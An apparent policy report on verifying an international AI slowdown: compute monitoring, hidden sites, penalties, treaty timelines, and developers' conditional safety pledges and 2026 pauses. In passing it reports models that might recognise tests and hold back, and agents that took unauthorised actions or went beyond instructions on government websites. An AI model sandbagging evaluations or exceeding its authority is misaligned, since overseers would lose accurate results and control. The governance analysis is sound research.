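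Even perfect equipment can prove only that a particular model gave particular answers. If the model recognised the test and held back, inspectors would accurately record a misleading result. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an audit scheme whose highest level includes continuous monitoring for active deception. The scheme's designers call that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". A halt or a cap on compute avoids this problem, because inspectors only have to count chips and establish what the chips are being used for.

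### Hidden sites

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites will be the first part of verification to become impractical. Satellites reliably reveal data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100 chips. Such a site fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of cooling found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. In one trial, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it.

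These limits come from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the study did not involve owners who were trying to hide their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

At half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 10¹⁹ operations a second. They would take about 28 hours to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues propose, and less than four months to reach 10²⁶. A site with 1,000 H100s, which satellites would probably miss, would reach the ceiling in 12 days.

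Sales records narrow the search for hidden chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, although it has matched only 15% to particular buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which is still enough for many secret sites. If every new chip went to a monitored building, however, the hidden stock would stop growing and slowly wear out.

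The people working on a frontier model may be easier to find than the buildings that house it. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited more than 1,200 to its first Gemini models. Anyone on a project of that size might report a violation, accidentally reveal one in an interview or talk to a foreign spy. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests rewards like those of the US securities regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. It also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

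These methods need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that used a small, carefully watched team. Such teams will become more practical as AI does more of the work. A right to inspect suspicious sites would help only if governments used it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection at short notice, and the host cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one.

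### Research, ideas and stolen weights

Some violations need very little hardware. Scher cites a study finding that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. An agreement could still slow this kind of research, because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and researchers eventually need big clusters to find out which are worth using.

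Making the research illegal would also drive people and money away. Scher guesses that effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Inspectors could watch the companies most able to break the rules. The 28 methods he lists include AI tools that read all of a company's code and report only violations, and full-time auditors like those at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. These auditors would resemble Amodei's embedded evaluators but answer to the agreement's inspectorate. AI systems that do research would be harder to find than human researchers because anyone can copy them, though monitoring them would raise fewer legal objections.

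Someone who leaves a laboratory can also take with them an idea for building AI more efficiently. Once the idea spreads, other developers need fewer chips for the same result, so smaller hidden sites become dangerous.

Stolen weights make compliance harder to check, because the thief gets the result of a huge training run without doing one that inspectors could detect. Openly released weights give everyone the same advantage. Running a model for millions of users still takes many chips, but Baker and colleagues doubt that a frontier model must run at large scale to be dangerous. A thief might need only enough hardware for one cyberattack.

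An agreement therefore has to protect weights as soon as a developer creates them. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that the United States might not need a deal if export controls and very strong protection of its weights preserved its lead. Without that protection, the country could lose its lead, and an agreement could fail even if every declared data centre complied with it.

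Baker and colleagues think that, as costs fall, inspectors will eventually be unable to monitor any given capability. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems while societies prepare defences against capabilities that will later become widespread. This view gives strong support for a delay but little for a permanent ban.

### Penalties

Inspectors will often find something suspicious without being able to prove a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate, demand more intrusive checks, or ask the owner to pause particular clusters. Governments could respond to a proven violation with sanctions, export controls or even sabotage.

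Controlling the chip supply is the strongest peaceful way to enforce an agreement against most countries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could restrain countries that never joined. A country without a large stock of chips would struggle to build a frontier model. But an embargo does not disable the chips a violator already has. Engineers could design chips that stop working unless inspectors regularly renew a licence, although making them tamper-proof is a major technical problem. Buyers would also worry about giving a rival the power to shut down their economy, so Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any shutdown.

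Losing access to foreign markets would hurt a company that depends on exports, but would do little to a secret state project. Broader trade sanctions could pressure a government. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that to get a mutual deal, the United States must be ready to threaten severe trade restrictions. The same threat could discourage violations later. But China could retaliate by withholding rare earths, and trade sanctions usually work slowly, so a determined developer might finish a model before they hurt.

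Nobody can easily punish the United States or China, and each can veto action by the UN Security Council. The most credible penalty for either is the other resuming its own AI development. For that threat to work, both would have to keep chips and skilled staff ready, which would also make it easier for either to leave the agreement.

### A pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman, a former chair of Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that an agreement between the two countries doesn't require trust. She thinks the two governments need to agree only on preventing the catastrophes that neither wants, such as AI that copies itself beyond human control. She thinks they should settle in advance which warning signs would oblige both to slow down or pause. Since perfect verification is impossible,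 she would make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that obeying the pact is the better choice.

Arms control supports her main point. The United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other when they agreed to eliminate a class of missiles in 1987, and Harack and colleagues credit new verification methods with helping to make that treaty possible. Rules against money laundering are a weaker precedent. The Financial Action Task Force, whose risk group Wagman chaired, publicly lists countries with poor controls, and banks then treat business with them as risky. This works on countries that need foreign banks, but the task force has never listed the United States or China, the two countries that an AI pact most needs to restrain.

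Whether cheating pays depends on what a government would gain from it. Let G be the gain if nobody notices, L the loss if inspectors catch it, and d the chance that they do. Cheating is a bad bet if

d > G ÷ (G + L).

If a violator would gain as much from undetected cheating as it would lose by being caught, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the gain is nine times the loss, inspectors need a 90% chance of detecting the violation. A superintelligence that let its owner ignore every penalty would make the gain too large for any realistic threat to balance. Inspectors would then have to discover the project early enough for somebody to stop it.

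Wagman's warning signs are useful for that reason, since they would trigger a slowdown while cheating still brought only a modest advantage. But outsiders could see few of them. They might notice a sudden rise in chip use, but the share of research that AI does and a model's attempts to manipulate its tests are visible mainly to people inside the company. Wagman accepts that evaluators inside companies do not solve the problem between rival states. Her pact would need American and Chinese laboratories to admit the other country's inspectors or their equipment. Both governments would then have to trust that equipment, even if they did not trust each other. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on simple, open designs, oversee the manufacturing and take random devices apart.

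### How certain a government needs to be

Under the first set of scores in the earlier game between two countries, waiting is the better choice if the other country is more than two-thirds likely to wait too. A government can therefore tolerate a chance of cheating of up to one-third. Suppose it begins by thinking that its rival is as likely to cheat as not. Inspectors catch a cheat with probability d and never accuse an honest country. If they find nothing, the chance that the rival is cheating falls from 50% to

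(1 − d) ÷ (2 − d).

This is below one-third if d is more than 50%, so fairly modest inspections would be enough. A government that began 80% sure of cheating would need inspections that work at least 87.5% of the time. The required rate also depends on the stakes. If the score for waiting while the rival races were −10 instead of 0, even the less suspicious government would need inspections that work about 92% of the time.

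Harack and colleagues treat the required certainty about compliance as a political choice, in which governments weigh extra confidence against expense, loss of secrecy, delay and slower computing. Governments differ in how much they fear the AI race and how much they fear losing it, so no technical study can determine a single right level of certainty. A government that expects a race to end in disaster whoever wins could accept quite weak inspections.

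The weakest method of detection limits how certain any government can be that others are complying. Suppose inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a false training log but only a 40% chance of finding a secret data centre, so a cheat will use the secret data centre. After a clean report, the less suspicious government should still put the chance of cheating at 37.5%, which is too high for it to wait. Checking 600 log segments instead of 60 would not change its decision, but raising the chance of finding the secret data centre to just over 50% would.

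## Whether agreement can come in time

Even an agreement with good inspections would be useless if a developer built superintelligence before the agreement took effect. Governments usually need years to negotiate and ratify limits on themselves, while the leading AI models improve within months.

### How long earlier agreements took

The table covers five attempts to govern a powerful technology, counted from when governments began to negotiate over a specific text.

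| Agreement | First serious talks | Signing | Entry into force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | June 1946 | Never | Never | Talks stopped after 3 years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 4 years 7 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969 | April 1972 | March 1975 | 5 years 8 months |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2 years 1 month |
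| Chicago Convention | November 1944 | December 1944 | April 1947 | 2 years 5 months |

Counting from an earlier date would make some of these agreements look much slower. Ireland proposed an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons in October 1958, more than eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. Governments began talks on protecting the ozone layer in January 1982, seven years before the Montreal Protocol took effect.

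The Baruch Plan failed partly because the two main powers could not agree on what should happen first. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mining onwards, and that no government be able to veto penalties for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only once these controls were working, so Soviet territory would have been opened to inspectors while only the United States had bombs. The Soviet Union wanted existing weapons banned and destroyed first, which would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check for secret bomb projects elsewhere. Stalin's scientists were already working on a bomb, so he might have refused either version. The UN commission handling the plan suspended its work in July 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb the next month.

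American and Chinese negotiators could easily get stuck in the same way over AI. China might want US chip controls relaxed before it admits inspectors, while the United States would want the inspectors first. The two governments could trade in small steps, for example one shipment of chips for each group of data centres that China opens to inspection, but each step would take time.

Disagreement over inspections also slowed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts that left the article on inspections blank, because Western European countries wanted their own agency to do the inspecting. Later compliance was good but incomplete. President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and nine have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea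 announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites for years but uncovered its secret weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War.

Leaving inspections out of the Biological Weapons Convention saved little time and made one of the largest breaches in the history of arms control much easier to hide. Governments took 33 months to get from a British draft to signing, only two months less than for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Much of the delay came from a Soviet demand, dropped in 1971, to ban chemical weapons in the same text. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and secretly developed biological weapons. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat,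 and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

### What made the quick ones quick

Negotiators took nine months to agree on the Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A few companies made most of these chemicals, and DuPont, the largest, supported international limits and expected to sell substitutes. The first text only required countries to halve their use of the main chemicals, CFCs, by the end of the 1990s. It needed just eleven ratifications to take effect, provided those countries accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, and members could not trade the chemicals with countries that stayed out.

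Members could also tighten limits on chemicals already in the protocol, by a two-thirds vote if necessary, without ratifying a new treaty. In 1990 they replaced the planned halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries moved their deadline up to 1996. Countries have since phased out about 99% of ozone-depleting chemicals. In 2018 scientists detected new emissions of a banned CFC in the atmosphere and traced much of them to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

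AI also has few producers, and even fewer companies make the chips and chipmaking machines. A coalition could withhold that hardware from countries that stayed out, much as the ozone treaty's members restricted trade with nonmembers. The treaty's procedure for tightening limits would suit a cap on training compute, because better algorithms allow more capable systems to be trained under the same cap each year. But countries could give up CFCs without losing military power, and their factories could switch to other chemicals. Superintelligence has no substitute that offers the same benefits, and forbidden training can't be detected by sampling the air, as CFC emissions can.

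At the Chicago conference, 52 states signed a convention on civil aviation after five weeks of talks. They had a strong reason to agree, because an airline cannot fly abroad unless other countries let it into their airspace. They also put off the hardest question, which was who could sell flights on which routes. The United States and Britain settled it between themselves at Bermuda in 1946, and other pairs of countries made similar deals. A provisional organisation started work in 1945 without waiting for full ratification. The Soviet Union did not attend the conference and joined only in 1970.

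Countries were slower to comply. They may opt out of particular aviation standards if they report how their own practices differ, and the organisation did not begin compulsory safety audits until 1999. By then the United States was restricting airlines from countries with weak regulators.

AI developers do not need foreign permission to train a model or use it internally, so they lack the main incentive that led countries to negotiate in Chicago. Their wish to sell abroad is a weaker incentive. Governments could more easily copy the provisional organisation by applying an AI agreement from the day they sign it, while legislatures consider ratification.

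### Ten doublings in three years

Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November that AI time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time, double about every 3.6 months. The longest they measured was 27 hours. Over a three-year negotiation, that rate would give

36 ÷ 3.6 = 10 doublings, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

The horizon would reach about 27,600 hours, or 14 years of full-time work. Even in the 25 months that the Montreal Protocol took, the horizon would double about seven times, to more than a year and a half of full-time work.

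The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives different doubling times depending on which models it includes. The table shows the time horizon each would imply after three years, starting from 27 hours and counting 2,000 hours as a year of work.

| Models included | Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Resulting horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 5.6 | 8 months of work |
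| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 8.4 | 4.5 years |
| METR's November estimate | 3.6 months | 10 | 14 years |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 12.3 | About 70 years |

The slowest doubling time is little more than twice the fastest, but the results differ about a hundredfold. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR revised its tasks for the January update, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Only five of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or longer had times measured from people doing them.

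Errors in the human times probably matter less for the trend than for individual scores. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with various allowances for those errors, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but at the November rate that would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months. METR may also have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test and that might change the doubling time too.

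The same proportional increase in the time horizon can be harder from some starting points than from others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may explain some of the rapid growth in earlier years, but not the rise since March 2025, when the horizon was already about an hour.

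The more serious doubt is whether the tests resemble real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's records of their own staff using AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes. If that ratio stayed constant, the horizon on real work would be about seven doublings, or two years, behind. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would give governments even more time. But he had little data from Anthropic, whose models may be ahead.

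Judgement is another weak point for AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have made fast progress in coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a computer can check, but they cannot easily do the same for choosing a research direction. Still, METR rated recent models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

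Progress may also speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the increase (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, outsiders cannot check the main finding properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

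In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reports that it has already built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, describes the planned system as one that could set its own research questions with less human supervision. He also reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day they worked themselves. If serious talks began in January 2027 and went as quickly as those in Montreal, an agreement would take effect in February 2029, almost a year after OpenAI's target. On the timetable of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would take effect in August 2031.

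A company may miss its target for building an automated researcher, and nobody knows how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence. Serious talks may also start much later than January 2027, since neither government looks likely to accept a delay during President Trump's term. If talks started when the next president takes office in January 2029, even a timetable as fast as Montreal's would run until early 2031.

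### How far ahead the United States is

The length of the American lead over China determines how long the United States could hold back alone while diplomats negotiate. Estimates of the lead depend on what people compare. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports on a Mozilla study of Chinese models with public weights. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls, China's immature chip technology and the American crackdown on training models with other models' outputs. Amodei puts the American lead at six to twelve months.

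Benchmark scores suggest a closer race between the US and China. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the gap is about 3%, the lowest on record, and that more Chinese developers are now matching DeepSeek's advances. But nobody can convert that percentage into how many months ahead the US is.

The gap in computing power is much wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye, of the research group Epoch AI, estimated Horinger's power from the cooling equipment in satellite photographs, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips it probably holds. Their central estimate is the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. The plausible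 range is 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3% to 12%. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus until at least 2028.

China's chip supply will not close the gap soon. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, and they think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

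A country with far fewer chips can still train a dangerous model. 81,000 H100s running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is fast but imprecise, would perform 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train. Colossus 2 could do the same run in about a day, but its extra capacity would be more useful for trying many ideas at once, or for running many more copies of a good AI researcher once someone had built one.

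In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because its real advantage is having about nine times China's AI computing power. As AI gets better at research and other work, each chip becomes more valuable, so a country with more chips could speed up again more quickly. According to Parrack, this could fail if China pooled its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate, if export controls stopped working, or if the United States lost its lead by accident. The argument is also weaker if a rival could gain a decisive advantage from one breakthrough before the extra chips made a difference.

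As Kokotajlo argues, a slowdown in the United States would probably slow China as well. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have less valuable algorithms to steal. But if China kept its present pace, the United States would lose a one-year lead less than halfway through a complete stop lasting the 25 months of the Montreal timetable, so a partial slowdown is more realistic.

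### What slowing measures would gain

Waiting periods would gain much less time than treaties take, going by the AI Futures Project's estimates. Lifland projects that a 60 to 90 day wait would gain two to five months, depending on the milestone, which is at most a fifth of the time the Montreal Protocol took. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying would gain two to four weeks if the leading developers kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress.

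Delaying one large training run gains even less time. Lifland estimates that postponing a pretraining run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if research continued, because researchers could use the six weeks to find better methods and apply them in the postponed run. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the delay in capabilities.

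All these figures are medians from wide ranges. A 60 to 90 day rule that started after January 2027 or exempted small improvements would gain less time. The estimates also depend on how much AI contributes to research, which METR's and Naam's evidence does not settle. If AI contributes less than the model assumes, taking the newest models away from researchers would slow research less, but governments would probably have had more time to begin with.

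A limit on research compute could gain more time. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they divide their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. In its example, a company spends 64% of its compute on improving capabilities. Regulators would cap that share, and the company would use the rest to serve customers or do safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosion of AI-driven research by a year. They think the delay would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use the year to put a more lasting agreement in place.

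elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, compare the cap with two other rules. Under a lag, companies must wait until an AI reaches a certain age, such as six months, before using it for research. Under a freeze, they may never use AI above a fixed level of ability for research. elifland and romeo slightly prefer the cap but would ideally combine it with a lag or freeze, because the cap slows research immediately while the other rules have more effect in the long run. As AI does a larger share of the research, relying on an older model holds a company back more.

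If a one-year delay moved OpenAI's automated researcher from March 2028 to March 2029, an agreement negotiated as quickly as the Montreal Protocol, the fastest precedent, would take effect just a month before it. Any setback in the talks would use up that month. An agreement that took as long as the slower precedents would still come years too late. No government has yet adopted a cap that would cause such a delay.

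### A narrow deal first

The United States and China could avoid waiting for dozens of governments by making a deal between themselves first and bringing in other countries later. If the deal needed no ratification, it could take effect on signature. But talks between two rivals can be slow too. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on limiting nuclear missiles in November 1969, signed a partial freeze in May 1972, and brought it into force that October. AI time horizons would double almost ten times over the same length of time. The freeze took that long even though each country could check it fairly easily by counting the other's launchers from satellites.

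Rival powers can agree faster if they leave out whatever they cannot check. By 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had argued for almost five years about inspections for a ban on nuclear tests. In July they dropped underground tests from the text and banned only those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect with its own instruments. They finished in less than two weeks, and the treaty took effect in October. More than a hundred other states joined later, but France and China refused and tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards. The nuclear powers kept testing underground, and a ban on all tests, which governments signed in 1996, has still not taken effect.

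A similar first deal on AI would limit only the largest data centres, which satellites can already find. For instance, both countries could suspend very large training runs for a year and let inspectors confirm that the chips were doing other work. They would leave smaller sites and most research into better algorithms for a later agreement, just as the test ban left underground tests. The two governments can agree quickly on a text that limits neither of them, as they did in September with the incident channel. Agreeing to suspend training would be harder, but still much easier than agreeing on a complete safety standard.

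The omissions would become more dangerous over time. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a capability that now needs one of the largest data centres would need a thirty-sixth of the computing power after two years. By then many more countries could build it, and smaller sites could do the forbidden work. Scher and colleagues also think a pact between only the two powers would probably fail within a couple of years, as the next most advanced country caught up. China and France did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, 22 years after it took effect. An AI deal would have to bring in the other capable states about ten times as quickly. It would probably start with the countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines, since they could withhold hardware from any state that refused to join.

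## How a developer can make its plans conditional on agreement

A developer can decide now what it will do if governments agree and what it will do if they don't. It can do this through a conditional commitment, a promise to act or hold back if others do the same or a stated event occurs. The leading companies have made several, but none requires a company to delay superintelligence until there is an international agreement, and some let a company relax its safeguards when a rival is careless.

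### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. It feared that the final stages of developing artificial general intelligence would become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building such a system first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

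This condition restrains OpenAI, because the company would have to stop competing if the condition were met. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival shares its values, takes enough care and is likely to succeed. By late 2026 more than one rival could plausibly claim to be within two years of such a system, and OpenAI still competes with all of them.

Later conditions mostly release a developer from restraint. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety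 Framework had a looser condition. The company described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on what others did.

The case for relaxing safeguards when a rival has none is sound for some kinds of misuse. If a rival's unguarded model already helps people build a weapon, attackers will use that model, and OpenAI's safeguards protect fewer people. The case is much weaker for loss of control, because a second uncontrolled system adds its own danger. These conditions can also trigger each other. If one careless release lets two other developers relax their safeguards, each can then cite the other as a reason to relax them further.

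In its newer statement of principles, OpenAI says it expects periods when it will need to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is close to making its work conditional on an agreement, but it is a prediction. The statement sets no trigger for a pause and includes no promise to stop.

### What Anthropic will do alone

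Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The commitment always had an escape clause. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it originally covered only an "extreme emergency". The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals were lax, but it now starts from weaker ones and adds to them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. As a result,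 Anthropic now keeps the weaker safeguards when nobody can tell how careful its rivals are, whereas the old policy kept the stricter ones.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now lists, for each level of capability, what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace.

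The two lists differ most for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic will consider that threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI plausibly causes progress in capabilities to double. It would then pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed. It wants the industry to go further, with each developer making a strong argument that nobody, including a foreign state or the company's own chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own.

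METR found in October that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before, probably because of AI. This comes close to meeting the second test but doesn't settle whether it is met, because Anthropic's policy uses a stricter baseline, the fastest extended progress the company has seen without much help from AI. Anthropic currently decides which comparison counts.

Anthropic has also made a few promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a significant lead, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make the strong argument or loses that lead. If its competitors have strong safeguards, it will at least match them. But Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic makes no promise for the case he considers most likely, a close competitor with worse safeguards. An international agreement would be most useful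 in that case. He also objects that Anthropic judges the strength of its own argument.

| Developer | Condition | What follows | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | A careful rival is close to finishing first | OpenAI stops competing and helps | Restrains |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its own requirements | Releases |
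| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Others do not adopt similar safeguards | Google DeepMind may not adopt them either | Releases |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic has a significant lead | It delays until it can argue for safety or loses the lead | Restrains, then releases |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Competitors have strong safeguards | It at least matches them | Restrains |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A close competitor has weaker safeguards | No stated promise | None |

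Anthropic's recommendations include an incentive to join a common regime. Developers would have to protect their models against the strongest attackers outside the regime, but members would not have to treat one another as threats. Anthropic also thinks that outside bodies should eventually judge developers' safety arguments, and that countries should harmonise the evidence they require.

### The pauses of 2026

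OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in 2026 without waiting for anyone else. In early August, OpenAI slowed work on Astra, then an unreleased model, because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 18 August it also announced a pause in some training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra as the reasons. The company had launched Astra by 11 September.

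A further pause followed in late September, when OpenAI stopped training its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

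Anthropic had paused some training earlier in the year, after Claude models took unauthorised actions. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. A list of criteria is a better condition than OpenAI's confidence, because someone other than the person who wants to resume can check whether the criteria have been met.

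On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work has not gone well enough by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

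On the same day, Anthropic announced a 14-day waiting period for each model that "advances the frontier", according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The waiting period covers internal use, which is unusual among companies' promises, but Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier. Amodei hopes to formalise such steps over time.

These pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop some of its work for weeks and survive commercially, but much weaker evidence that one would wait years for a treaty. Each company chose when to stop and kept control over when to restart, and neither stopped everything. The technical effect may also be small, since the AI Futures Project estimates that a six-week delay to one training run puts off dangerous capabilities by only days.

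Both companies say they want something broader. In August Sam Altman wrote that the field would have to coordinate on shared safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). The next month he told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. In June Anthropic had called for a way to slow or pause that would let developers verify that competitors worldwide had done so. Baltimore Star's *AI firm urges coordinated slowdown if risks become too high* contrasts this with OpenAI's position at the time, that democratic governments must ultimately make the rules.

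### The parts of a sound condition

A developer that wants its superintelligence plans to depend on agreement has to write down six things. The right-hand column gives example wording.

| Part | Wording that leaves a way out | Wording that an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| The act it blocks | "Deploying superintelligence" | Selling a model, or using it to improve later models, once it passes a named test of AI research |
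| The trigger | "Adequate international coordination" | The agreement is in force in the United States and China, and inspectors have started work |
| The certifier | The developer's management | A named outside body that must publish its decision within 60 days |
| The review date | "As circumstances change" | 1 January 2028 and every six months after that |
| The fallback | "We will reassess" | Limited use, with a national regulator's approval and evaluators inside the company |
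| The cost of breaking it | Bad publicity | Loss of a large deposit, and the certifier's right to go to court |

The condition must block internal use too, and an early marker must trigger it before the company has built superintelligence. It should still allow safety testing, so that researchers can use the waiting time. The company must also be able to stop. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's new policy no longer ensures that Anthropic stays physically able to pause.

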